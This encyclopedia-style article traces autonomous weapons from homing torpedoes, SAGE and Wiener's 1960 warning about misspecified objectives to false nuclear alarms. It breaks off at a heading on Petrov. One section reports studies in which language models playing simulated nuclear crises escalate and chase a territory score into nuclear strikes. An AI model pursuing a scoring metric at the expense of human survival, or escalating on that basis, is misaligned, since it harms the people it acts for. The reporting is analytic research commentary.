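# Autonomous weapons and early concern about AI, from the warnings of the 1960s to present-day war

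## What an autonomous weapon is, and what machines already did in war by 1960

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. It can be a drone, a ship's gun or a simple mine, and it need not contain any artificial intelligence. Public worry about such machines goes back to about 1960. By then the United States had begun to run its air defence through computers, and the mathematician Norbert Wiener had warned of what a learning machine might do if someone put it in charge of a nuclear war. Scientists, soldiers, film-makers and campaigners have continued the argument since. They have feared that a machine might attack civilians because it fails to tell them from fighters, and that a machine acting faster than its operators can think might start a war that nobody chose.

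The argument was still unresolved in November 2026, when governments met in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the 1980 UN treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. They agreed to work for two more years on an instrument for autonomous weapons but gave no mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, according to *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), a report from the Turkish news channel Anews. Much of the earlier discussion had been about what such an instrument would cover.

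### Definitions

Other writers most often start from the American definition. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that sets American policy on these weapons, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The first directive, from 2012, used nearly the same wording. Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a ban, noted that the newer version drops the word "human" before "operator". The change matters little, since the glossary defines an operator as a person.

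The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), based in Geneva, promotes international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, which requires attackers to distinguish civilians from fighters and to avoid disproportionate harm. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) defines autonomous weapons much as the Pentagon does, as those that can "select and engage one or more targets without further human intervention". The ICRC explains that sensors measure heat, shape, speed, weight or a radar echo, and the weapon strikes when the readings match a "target profile", a general description of a kind of target. The person who switches it on therefore "does not choose, or even know, the specific target(s)", in the words of an earlier ICRC position statement, nor the precise time and place of the strike. The ICRC concludes that a commander has to judge in advance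 whether every strike the weapon might make would be lawful, across the whole area and period in which it is active.

The ICRC considers a mine an autonomous weapon, though an unsophisticated one. Its target profile may be no more than "something heavy enough to press the plate". The American directive does not apply to mines.

The word "select" causes most of the difficulty in defining an autonomous weapon. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), an article from the law-of-war centre at the West Point military academy, treats the capacity to select a target without a person as the core of the definition. But a person can choose a target more or less precisely. Suppose an officer sees a column of six tanks on a road and sends a missile that will pick one of them. Under the American directive, the officer has made the selection because the column is a "specific target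 group", and the missile is only semi-autonomous. Suppose instead that the officer sends the same missile into a valley with instructions to hit any tank of a certain model. The directive does not accept a class of tank as a specific group, so the missile makes the selection and is autonomous.

States have not agreed on a binding definition, but a group of government experts adopted a text by consensus on 4 September 2026. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, reported this to the meeting that prepared the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026), a Greek news report, summarizes the text as covering one or more weapons that, working together, can identify, select and strike a target with force and without human intervention. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the chair called the text "a working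 characterization" before it was adopted and explained that it depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers built it for. He also made much the same distinction as the Americans between a formation that the attackers have selected themselves and a category within which the weapon selects the targets. Turkey's delegate joined the consensus on the understanding that the text creates no new legal obligations.

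### The steps of an attack, and the place of the person

An attack can be simplified to five steps: detecting something, identifying it, deciding whether to attack it, firing, and assessing the result. A person can be involved in some of these steps and not others. In the definitions, selecting a target means identifying it and deciding whether to attack it, and engaging it means firing.

The gun that many warships carry as a last defence against missiles goes through all five steps in a few seconds. The best-known model, the American Phalanx, has been at sea since 1980. Its radar sweeps the sky and picks up an echo. A computer compares the echo's speed and course with preset limits to distinguish a missile heading for the ship from something passing by. The decision to shoot comes next. Motors swing the barrels towards the point where the missile will be, and the gun fires. Meanwhile, the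 radar tracks both the missile and the shells, and the computer corrects the aim until the target breaks up.

With a person *in the loop*, the gun gets ready to fire but shoots only when an operator presses the button. With a person *on the loop*, the gun fires by itself on whatever falls within the limits, while an operator watches the console and can stop it. Guns of this kind usually work this way, and the ICRC describes them as human-supervised weapons whose user can cancel or suspend an attack. With a person *out of the loop*, no one can intervene in time.

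A crew can pass from the second condition to the third without touching a switch. A missile flying a little below the speed of sound covers about 300 metres a second. If the ship's radar first detects it 25 kilometres away, the crew has some 80 seconds. If it gets within a kilometre and a half, where the gun can hit it, the crew has five seconds, or fewer if the missile is supersonic. The button that stops the gun still works, but the crew has no time to make a sound judgement before pressing it. Supervision therefore depends on the enemy's speed as much as on the design of the console. The US Department of Defense recognises that timing matters in its definition of a supervised weapon, which must allow operators to end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". The same directive exempts supervised weapons that defend crewed ships and bases from its most senior review.

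The example also shows why outsiders find it hard to tell whether an autonomous weapon carried out a particular killing. The gun, the shells and the wreckage are the same whichever mode the captain chose. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that public information does not always show how far people took part in individual attacks. It also warns that a drone that looks like a robot may be remotely operated, with a pilot making every decision about targets.

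The ICRC finds that armed forces have so far typically used autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, in places without civilians, and that a human operator supervises almost all of these weapons in real time. Mines are the main exception. A missile coming at a ship is a military target by its nature, and a few measurements are enough to recognise it. A man in a field is much harder to identify as a target, because he may be a soldier, a farmer, or a soldier trying to surrender, and his status can change between when someone activates the weapon and when it strikes.

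### When software recommends and a person approves

Keeping a person in the loop everywhere might amount to little, as the American category of semi-autonomous weapons shows. Under the directive, a weapon may find, track and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank those selected, time the shot and home in at the end. It remains semi-autonomous as long as an operator keeps control over the decision to select the target.

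A decision-support system is software that recommends targets or actions for a person to approve or reject. Because it does not fire weapons itself, the ICRC leaves it outside its definition of autonomous weapons. Yet the person who approves a recommendation may know nothing about the target except what the software shows on the screen. Whether that approval is more than a formality depends on the time available, whether there is other evidence to consult, and the well-documented human tendency to trust automated recommendations too readily.

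People tend to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, a weakness psychologists call automation bias. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick demonstrated it in a 1999 study in which volunteers monitored instruments during a simulated flying task. Some volunteers also had a very reliable but imperfect computer that monitored the instruments and gave them instructions. The volunteers without this help did better on the monitoring task. Those with the computer missed events when it failed to alert them, and they followed its wrong advice even when it contradicted their training and other visible instruments that were working correctly.

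These were volunteers in a simulator, and a trained crew might do better. Still, the finding weakens the common assumption that adding a person to a machine can only make the pair safer. The more often the machine is right, the less reason its user has to check it, and a user who seldom checks will probably miss its errors.

### Torpedoes that steered by sound

Weapons that steered themselves to a target were in service long before any weapon carried a digital computer. In 1943 both sides in the Battle of the Atlantic began using torpedoes that homed on noise. The US Navy called the American one the Mark 24 "mine" to keep its nature secret. Aircraft dropped it near a submarine that had just dived, and it circled until its four hydrophones (underwater microphones) picked up the sound of a propeller. Simple electronics then compared the loudness at each hydrophone and steered the torpedo towards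 the source. Allied aircraft sank their first submarines with it in May 1943.

The German T5 torpedo, or *Zaunkönig* ("wren"), steered toward the propeller noise of the warships that escorted convoys. In September 1943 submarines used it in a battle around two Atlantic convoys and sank three escorts, but the German command believed they had sunk twelve. Because the torpedo could also home in on the submarine that fired it, crews had orders to dive deep and go quiet after a shot. From there they had to guess how many ships they had sunk by counting the explosions they heard.

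The Allies soon countered the torpedo by having escorts tow a noisemaker on a long cable. It was louder than the escorts' propellers, so the torpedo steered toward it instead. The torpedo was working as designed, but its makers had wanted it to hit ships and had built it to steer toward loud sounds, and the Allies exploited that difference.

The present American directive would class a homing torpedo as semi-autonomous if tactics made it as likely as possible that the seeker would meet only the target the operator selected. An aircraft that dropped a Mark 24 onto the swirl left by a diving submarine, with no ship nearby, came close to meeting this condition. A T5 running through a convoy, where the loudest propeller might belong to any of several ships, met it much less well. In 1943 nobody had reason to care about the classification, because the torpedo ran for some minutes in a stretch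 of sea where almost everything that made a noise was taking part in the war.

### SAGE

SAGE, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, was a far larger system, a network of computers for air defence. After the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, American planners had to consider a mass bomber raid over the Arctic. Air defence then relied on people who watched radar screens, telephoned what they saw to a control centre and moved markers on a map, and a mass raid would have overwhelmed them. Engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology designed the network to do this work, and IBM built the computers, each with tens of thousands of vacuum tubes. The first centre began operating in New Jersey in 1958. By the early 1960s there were more than twenty, including one underground in Ontario, because Canada and the United States had put their air defence under a joint command.

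Equipment at each radar station turned echoes into numbers and sent them by telephone line to the computer, which combined the reports from many radars on one map. For every aircraft it was already following, the computer predicted the next position, looked for an echo nearby, and used the match to calculate a new speed and heading. It also compared these tracks with the flight plans filed by airlines and air forces, so aircraft that matched no flight plan stood out. Once an operator had assigned a fighter to a target, the computer calculated an interception course and radioed steering instructions to the fighter. In some aircraft, these instructions could go straight to the autopilot.

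SAGE was semi-automatic, as its name suggests, with people in the loop to decide what the tracks meant and what to do about them. Operators sat at round screens and selected symbols by aiming a light gun, a pistol-shaped sensor that signaled the chosen point to the computer. An identification officer judged whether an unexplained track was a lost airliner or an enemy, and could have a fighter sent up to look. A weapons director chose which fighter or missile to send against each intruder. SAGE was also an early example of what is now called a decision-support system, and most of its operators saw the sky only as symbols that the computer had drawn.

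People already had a smaller role in one part of the network. From 1959 SAGE could direct the Bomarc, a pilotless interceptor that could carry a nuclear warhead. An operator chose the target, and people gave the order to launch. The computer then steered the missile by radio until it was near the bomber, when the missile's own radar took over the guidance. Unlike a fighter, the Bomarc had no pilot who could see that the target was a Canadian airliner and turn away.

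No enemy bomber fleet ever came, so nobody learned how the operators would have managed with hundreds of tracks on their screens and the computer proposing an intercept for each.

### From hours to minutes

SAGE was designed to defend against bombers, but the threat changed before it was finished. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile, a rocket that throws its warhead into space and lets it fall on another continent. A bomber flying at 800 kilometres an hour needs ten hours to cover 8,000 kilometres, while a ballistic missile, travelling at several kilometres a second, needs about half an hour. Radar cannot detect the missile until it has climbed above the horizon, so radars in the far north could give about fifteen minutes' warning. A missile launched from a submarine off the coast might leave less time.

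In those hours, an officer with a doubtful track on the screen could wait for the next radar sweep, telephone the aviation authorities, or send a pilot to read the markings on the tail. A president could order bombers into the air as a precaution and call them back if the alarm proved false. No pilot could inspect an incoming missile, so officers could only check one sensor against another. SAGE also had no weapon that could stop a warhead in flight. The president still had to decide whether to fire back, and whether to do it before the enemy's warheads destroyed the missiles waiting on the ground. Officers had a quarter of an hour to make sure the radar echoes came from real missiles, reach the president, explain the situation and pass on his order. If he ordered a launch, nobody could recall the missiles.

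## Norbert Wiener's warning of 1960 and Arthur Samuel's reply

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Norbert Wiener considered it quite possible that someone would give a learning machine the job of making wartime decisions within fifteen minutes when a president could not. He argued that such a machine might win a nominal victory while the country was destroyed. Wiener was a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. He had worked on aiming anti-aircraft guns in the Second World War but had refused military work since 1947. He first gave the argument as a lecture in Chicago in December 1959, and *Science* published it on 6 May 1960.

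Wiener argued that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers". He was rejecting the common, reassuring belief that nothing can come out of a machine unless someone has put it in, and that its makers can therefore always step in and change what it does. His evidence was a program that played checkers (draughts).

### How a program beat the man who wrote it

Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, had written the program and published an account of it in 1959. Wiener describes the method in simplified form in *God and Golem, Inc.*, his short 1964 book about cybernetics and religion. At each turn, the program lists the legal moves and scores the position each would produce. It measures features of the position, such as the number of pieces, their freedom to move (mobility) and the squares they control (command), then multiplies each by a weight and adds the results.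 It plays the move with the highest total.

A program with fixed weights plays rigidly, and a trick that beats it once will beat it every time. Samuel's program could change its weights. It periodically stopped playing, reviewed its past games and looked for the weights that best matched the games it had won. Wiener mentions weights of 9 for command, 4 for mobility and 4 for pieces, which might instead have been 10, 3 and 2. In an invented example, one move gains three points of mobility and another gains one point of command. With the first set of weights, the moves score 12 and 9, so the program plays for mobility. With the second set, they score 9 and 10, so it plays for command without anyone at IBM telling it to.

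Wiener reported that after ten to twenty hours of play, the program could beat Samuel fairly consistently. Samuel admitted that he was no expert, and with more practice he beat it again. Wiener inferred from the period when the program was winning that Samuel had not foreseen all its habits, since otherwise he should have had no difficulty in beating it. This doesn't quite follow, because a checkers program might win through accuracy alone, just as an adding machine is quicker than its designer but never surprises him. But Wiener needed only to show that a program can arrive at a way of playing that its author did not choose, and the changing weights establish that regardless of who wins.

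### From checkers to nuclear war

Wiener expected that people would want a learning machine to decide when to press the button in what was then called push-button war. He thought that simpler automata that did not learn were probably already in use for such warfare.

A learning machine needs a record of past games. Samuel's program could build one in a few days, but nobody has one for nuclear war, and Wiener thought nobody ever could. Fighting enough real wars to train a machine would probably wipe out humanity, and weapons would change so much in the meantime that the early experience would be useless. The machine would therefore have to learn from war games, as officers do.

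In checkers, the rule for winning covers everything the players are trying to do, but in a war game someone has to write a rule that turns a country's wishes into something a computer can count. If the rule leaves out part of what the country wants, Wiener wrote, the machine may well produce a policy that wins "a nominal victory on points" while sacrificing everything else, including national survival. Researchers now call this a misspecified objective, a goal given to a machine that differs from what its makers want.

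An invented example shows how a small mistake can lead to a bad result. In a war game, the home country has 100 units of value, counting people, cities and forces together, and its larger enemy has 150. The designers score each policy as enemy losses minus own losses, which sounds sensible because it rewards damage to the enemy and penalises damage at home.

| Policy | Enemy losses | Own losses | Score |
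|---|---|---|---|
| Hold fire and negotiate | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Strike the enemy's missile bases | 40 | 20 | +20 |
| Fire everything at once | 150 | 100 | +50 |

The third policy gets the best score even though it destroys both countries. The mistake is in the scoring rule, which lets the ruin of an enemy city fully offset the ruin of one at home. The computer has subtracted correctly, and more practice will only make it settle on this policy more firmly.

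The designers could add a condition that the home country must survive. Wiener allowed for this in *God and Golem*, where he wrote that the machine would pursue victory even through "the extermination of your own side" unless the definition of victory explicitly included survival. But the designers would also have to define survival. If it means that at least one unit remains, then a strike that destroys the whole enemy force and 95 of the home country's units meets the condition and scores 55, more than mutual destruction. Counting the home country's losses three times would work better here, because both attacks would score below zero and the machine would hold fire. But it might also give in to any threat, which the country may not want.

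Designers can repair only the faults they have thought of. Wiener made the same point about fail-safe devices, which make equipment fail harmlessly. He thought they were useful against dangers engineers already understand but had very little value against dangers nobody has recognised.

People normally find such faults by watching what happens, and then correct them. Finally, Wiener argued that a fast machine leaves no time for this. He pointed out that a switch is not enough, because the operator also has to know when to use it. His example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt because he learns six months too late that he has made far more bottles than he can sell. The owner could have stopped the factory on any day of those six months, but the operator of a machine that controls missiles would have only minutes, and stopping it after a launch would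 change nothing. Wiener concluded that people who use a machine too fast for them to intervene had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

Wiener's argument is conditional, and he had little evidence that anyone was building the machine he described. In *God and Golem* he wrote only that he knew of nothing to contradict the assumption that the Soviet Union, the United States or both were toying with the idea.

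### Samuel's refutation

Samuel replied in *Science* on 16 September 1960, adding "A Refutation" to Wiener's title. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces the core of his reply. Samuel wrote that a machine "is not a genie". It does not work by magic, has no will and, apart from the occasional malfunction, puts out only what has been put in. He argued that any intentions it seems to have are those of its programmer, who either specified them in advance or supplied the rules for deriving them. He added that anyone who disagreed must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion.

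Wiener had introduced the genie by retelling the story from the *Arabian Nights* in which a fisherman frees a genie that has vowed to destroy him. He had also compared intelligent machines to the clever Greek slaves who must often have dominated their Roman masters. Samuel's reply works well against these passages because both comparisons depend on a servant with wishes of its own.

The argument about the war game holds without such a servant, because the disaster requires only a faulty rule, a search good enough to find the policy that exploits the fault, and too little time for anyone to intervene. The computer in the table above does not have to want anything. This is consistent with Samuel's wording. He accepted that a machine could have "subsidiary intentions" derived from the programmer's, and the decision to fire everything is a subsidiary intention derived from an instruction to maximize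 one number.

Wiener also used W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", which fits the argument much better than the genie does. A couple use a talisman to wish for £200, and the money arrives as compensation for the death of their son in a factory accident. They get what they asked for, but they had not thought to specify that their son should live.

Wiener and Samuel held similar views on whether machines have a will of their own. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) commented on a paper that Wiener had written in 1952. He quoted Wiener's statement that the dangers of the machine were not "those of an independent will" but those of "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings". Samuel himself had argued something close to this in 1960.

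Samuel was harsher about the later Wiener, who he thought had developed "an almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation. He judged Wiener's fears "largely unjustified" because the computer had contributed so much to human progress. But we can infer little about a learning machine in charge of missiles from the benefits of storing and processing information, and in 1981 no government was known to have built such a machine.

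Samuel's point about responsibility still holds, because a machine with no intentions of its own cannot be blamed for what it does. Wiener agreed, but he expected people to blame machines anyway. He wrote in *God and Golem* that people who face a terrible decision like to shift responsibility for it onto chance, onto their superiors or onto "a mechanical device which one cannot fully understand". He compared this to giving some members of a firing squad blank cartridges so that no one knows who fired a fatal shot. He predicted that the official who pushes the button in the next atomic war would ease his conscience in the same way.

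Deciding which people are responsible is harder. Samuel had written the checkers program, set its goal and played against it himself. With a war machine, officers would design the game, engineers would write the learning program, and politicians would decide to rely on the result. The final policy might be one that none of them intended. Under Samuel's principle, the blame falls on this group, but the principle includes no rule for dividing it among them.

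### "When not to push the button"

Wiener returned to the subject in *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, an interview that U.S. News & World Report published on 24 February 1964, about three weeks before he died. Asked whether military decisions now required computers, he said that they did, and that people could use computers very unwisely. He would be surprised if nobody was considering the nuclear button "from the learning-machine point of view". He argued that nobody had the experience to be an expert in atomic war, so anyone who programmed a war game had to invent the measure of success. A computer might then "win the war technically and destroy everything".

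In the same issue Robert Fano, who directed a large computing project at MIT, took a position closer to Samuel's. He compared the computer to a knife, which is dangerous in irresponsible hands but which nobody would ban. The comparison does not suit a program that searches through strategies and returns one its user has never considered, because the user cannot foresee the program's effect as they can a knife's.

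Wiener still wanted computers to inform the decision. He called for systems that would predict the results of pressing the button in many different situations and, just as importantly, "tell us when not to push the button". Today this would be a decision-support system with a preference for restraint. That preference makes sense because a president wrongly advised to wait can usually reconsider a minute later, whereas a launch cannot be undone. But waiting can also be irreversible if an enemy first strike could destroy the president's own missiles.

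A forecast has the same problem as the war game, because somebody still has to estimate the damage. Wiener complained in *God and Golem* that those who guessed the least damage could present themselves as patriots. But a forecast has an advantage over a score, because a president who reads that a policy will kill 80 million of his own citizens can reject it for that reason. He could not see those deaths in a score of +50.

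### Language models in command

Computers played war games long before language models did. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, cite earlier research that found heavily automated war games were more likely to end in nuclear use. One suggested explanation was that the programs gave too little weight to the non-material harms of war. Wiener had made essentially the same complaint about the rule for victory.

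Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, are programs that learn from enormous amounts of text and answer in words. The machine Wiener had in mind would instead have learned by playing war games for points. A language model learns about nuclear war mainly from what people have written about it.

Rivera and colleagues tested five language models from 2023: GPT-4, GPT-4-Base (an unrefined version of GPT-4), GPT-3.5, Claude 2 and Llama 2. In each simulation, one model played all eight countries. The researchers gave every country a short history and a set of goals, and told the model that its actions would have real consequences. On each of fourteen simulated days, the countries chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to nuclear attack. Another language model then described the consequences. Some simulations began with an invasion or a cyberattack, and others in peace.

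All five models escalated in some form, in ways that were hard to predict. Most escalated even when the simulation began in peace. The countries tended to enter arms races, and in rare cases a model launched nuclear weapons. Some of the reasons the models gave were based on deterrence or the advantage of striking first.

The researchers warn that the wording of the instructions probably influenced the results. They treat GPT-4-Base separately because it lacked the additional training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harm. Much newer models have replaced all five, so the experiment is now mainly of historical interest.

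Two years later, Kenneth Payne of King's College London simulated longer crises with newer models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from thirty steps that ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. Payne adapted this ladder from Herman Kahn, the American strategist who also imagined a doomsday machine. Each step had a number between −95 and 1000, but the models saw only descriptions in words. To simulate accidents, Payne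 gave any action at the nuclear level a 5 to 15 per cent chance of being raised by one to three steps.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Games at step 450 or above | Games that reached full nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 12 of 14 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 9 of 14 | 2, both by accident |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 11 of 14 | 1, by choice |

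The win counts exclude games that a model played against itself, but the totals of 14 count each of those games twice. Step 450 is a limited nuclear strike on a military target.

Payne reports that models used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind intended for the battlefield, in 20 of 21 games, or 95 per cent. The true number may be smaller, because this figure covers every action numbered 450 or above. Two of these, at 850 and 950, are threats against cities or preparations to attack them.

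Some of the paper's footnotes also say that GPT-5.2 chose full nuclear war, which is 1000 on the ladder. According to the main text, it chose 950 in one game and 725 in another, and accidents raised both to 1000. The ladder supports this, since 1000 is one step above 950 and three above 725. Only Gemini chose full nuclear war deliberately, on the fourth turn of a game.

No model chose any of the eight steps that involved a concession. The mildest step they chose was a return to pre-crisis positions, which they took 45 times, or about 7 per cent of the time. Nuclear escalation rarely made an opponent back down. After an action at 450 or above, opponents de-escalated in 18 per cent of cases according to the main text and in 14 per cent (4 of 28) according to the appendix.

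GPT-5.2's behavior changed most between the two kinds of game. It usually held back and lost when there was no deadline, but escalated to 450 or higher in every game that had one. Payne suggests that training on human ratings had made the model reluctant to escalate, and that the prospect of certain defeat could overcome this reluctance, though he notes that nobody outside OpenAI can confirm this. The games with deadlines also used different crises, so he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the crisis.

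The scoring makes the experiment similar to Wiener's war game. After each turn, the side that had chosen the higher step gained territory, roughly in proportion to the gap between the two sides' choices, and a lead of five points won the game outright. Nuclear strikes weakened both sides' forces, but there was no penalty for civilian deaths. An outcome counted as mutual destruction only if both sides chose full nuclear war on the same turn.

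In a game between two copies of Claude, one copy was nearly four points behind on the fifth turn. Two turns later, it threatened its opponent's major cities while the opponent made a lesser nuclear threat, and the copy that had been behind won immediately. GPT-5.2 explained its choice of 725 by writing that it was "losing on the only victory metric (territory)", and the strike made sense by that metric.

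This can be read as support for Wiener, since the models pursued points despite consequences that no government would accept. It can also be read as a fault in the experiment, since Payne wrote the rule and some of his instructions strongly encouraged nuclear use. All three games that reached full nuclear war used one of two scenarios. In one, Payne told the models that "success requires decisive nuclear action". In the other, he told them that "all options must be considered" when the nation faced annihilation.

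Payne answers a related objection, that the Cold War setting steered the models, by noting that the same profiles and scenarios produced very different play. This is good evidence that the models differ from one another, but territory decided the winner in all 21 games, so it does not show how any of them would play if the rules counted their own dead. A proper test of Wiener's claim would run the same crises under both rules.

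Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few to establish all his findings firmly, that the crises are a small sample, and that newer models might behave differently. He had no human players for comparison, although he cites a 2024 study by Max Lamparth and colleagues in which language models acted more aggressively than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Some of his counts are inconsistent. He counts eight comeback victories in a table and twelve in the text, under somewhat different definitions, and he describes the twelve as 35 per cent of the games, although twelve of 21 is 57 per cent.

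Payne writes that no one proposes that large language models should make nuclear decisions, but he expects them to help select targets and assess the risk of escalation. Rivera and colleagues also thought the models were more likely to advise than to command independently, and they warned that officers might come to follow the advice with little thought of their own. An officer receiving such advice would need to know how the model's instructions defined success, and that a model that advised restraint in an open-ended exercise might advise a nuclear strike when the instructions set a deadline.

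## False alarms of nuclear attack, 1960 to 1983

The computers that the superpowers used in nuclear defence after 1960 did less than the machine Wiener feared. They processed radar and satellite signals so that officers could judge whether missiles were on the way, and people still decided whether to fire back. Several times the screens showed an attack that was not happening. Four of these false alarms became famous, and most popular accounts make them more dramatic than the official records do.

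### The moon over Greenland, October 1960

The first radar of the American missile warning system was at Thule in northern Greenland. *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, an official Air Force study by Ray, traces the system to a June 1955 request for three radar sites in the far north. On 5 October 1960, only a few days after it began working, the Thule radar picked up strong echoes from the moon rising over Norway.

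A radar finds an object's distance by timing the echo of each pulse. An echo from the moon takes about two and a half seconds to return, and by then the Thule radar had sent out many more pulses. The computer matched the echo to a later pulse, so it placed the moon a few thousand kilometres away, where a missile might be. The North American air defence command (NORAD) in Colorado received a warning of attack.

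Wright's *The Moon and Nuclear War* (2015) says the signals indicated a massive Soviet attack with 99.9 per cent certainty. Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip* reports a warning of dozens of missiles and says NORAD was at its maximum alert level. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents from the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, gives a less dramatic account. Drawing on a secret history written for the Pentagon, it reports only that echoes from the moon generated a warning, which people quickly understood to be false. The computer's programmers had not considered such echoes, so the figure of 99.9 per cent, if the computer did produce it, can only have measured how well the echoes fitted the pattern they expected from missiles.

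In the usual account, Air Marshal Roy Slemon, NORAD's Canadian deputy commander, doubted the warning and asked where Nikita Khrushchev was. The Soviet leader was in New York for a United Nations meeting, which made a Soviet attack on the United States seem unlikely. Engineers then changed the system to ignore the moon.

### A test on the live screens, November 1979

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report to the Senate, describes the two kinds of sensor the Americans had by 1979. Satellites detected the heat of a rocket motor soon after launch, and radars tracked the missile itself minutes later. NORAD's computers analysed the data and sent the results to the Pentagon, to a reserve command post and to Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles. The satellites, and the radars that watched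 for submarine-launched missiles, also sent their data directly to all four posts, so officers could compare what NORAD sent with what the sensors had detected.

On 9 November 1979, while technicians were testing software on NORAD's computers, a simulated mass attack appeared on the live warning display, although the sensors had detected nothing. The system automatically sent the false warning to the other command posts.

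Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979) forwarded the explanation that Defense Secretary Harold Brown wrote for President Jimmy Carter. According to Brown, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed anomalies in less than sixty seconds, and NORAD's staff began to notice them after about a minute. NORAD's display showed more than 200 incoming submarine-launched missiles, but the radars were working normally and detected none, and the satellites had detected no launches. Senior officers conferred and rejected the warning less than six minutes after the first alarm. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives the time from the appearance of the test data to NORAD's assessment that no attack was under way as eight minutes. Meanwhile, ten fighters had taken off, and the airborne command post from which a president could direct a nuclear war had taken off without the president on board.

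The November alarm came at about 10.50 a.m. in Washington, not at 3 a.m. as in the popular version, which UPI (2019) repeats. Robert Gates, later defence secretary, wrote in his memoirs that an aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, and reported first 250 missiles and then 2,200. Brzezinski was within a minute of telephoning Carter when the aide called again to say that other warning systems showed nothing. Brzezinski may have been remembering the alarm of June 1980, which came at night. The fault in June put twos in place of zeros, so a figure like 2,200 fits that alarm better.

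Some accounts also overstate the military reaction. Global Issues' *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019) says that American bombers and missiles were on full alert, and the Union of Concerned Scientists says that missile crews were on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their planes. But Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated and that nobody had ordered a higher alert for any nuclear force. Brown had reasons to sound reassuring, but his memo was top secret and Carter could have checked it.

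Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape. The National Security Archive calls this a distortion, because the software was there for a test and nobody could explain how it reached the warning display. General James Hartinger, NORAD's commander, wrote in March 1980 that tests had failed to reproduce the fault, and left open whether the cause was human error, computer error or both. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for testing, but its superiors had refused for lack of funds.

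The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, protested in a message that Secretary of State Cyrus Vance (1979) gave to Carter. Brezhnev called the false signal "fraught with a tremendous danger" and insisted that such errors be excluded, "not 99 but all 100 per cent". The United States replied that his message was "inaccurate and unacceptable" and that US forces were under reliable control. But Marshall Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet affairs, wrote privately that such false alerts were not rare and that the complacency about them disturbed him.

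### Twos in place of zeros, June 1980

At about 2.26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, SAC's screen showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, and eighteen seconds later it showed more. SAC telephoned NORAD, whose staff had no sign of any launch. The duty controller still ordered bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines, because an attack would destroy any bombers on the ground. The screen cleared, then showed missiles launched from the Soviet Union. Later the Pentagon's screen showed missiles launched from submarines. A fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) sent to the Pentagon confirms that the sensors were working throughout and detected no launches.

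Hart and Goldwater found that officers at every command post had rejected the data within minutes. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers changed in a way that no real attack would produce, and displays at different posts showed different attacks. Stopping the precautions took longer. The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat, because its crew was following a procedure already under way.

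The fault was in the equipment that sent messages out of NORAD. To check that its lines were open, NORAD constantly transmitted a message in the same format as a real warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. A circuit failed and changed some of the zeros to twos at random. The message format mattered at least as much as the circuit, whose price of 46 cents drew much of the press's attention, because one wrong digit could turn a line check into a nuclear warning. NORAD's staff also had no screen that showed the messages they were sending out.

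On 6 June engineers reran the system in the same configuration to find the fault. The fault recurred, and SAC's crews started their engines again. Brown later wrote to Carter that engineers could not make the suspected circuit fail again in tests, and Carter put an exclamation mark beside the sentence. NORAD changed the message format and added a display of outgoing messages. SAC told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's warnings with the direct sensor data before alerting the bombers.

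Hart and Goldwater concluded that the June alarms had not brought the United States close to nuclear war. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, said that the recent false warnings had "nearly caused an international crisis", and in 1985 GAO testified that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The senators were right that many more people would have had to act before anyone launched a weapon. But, as the political scientist Scott Sagan has argued, officers might have been readier to believe the same alarm if it had come during a political crisis or a Soviet missile test.

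### Stanislav Petrov, September 1983

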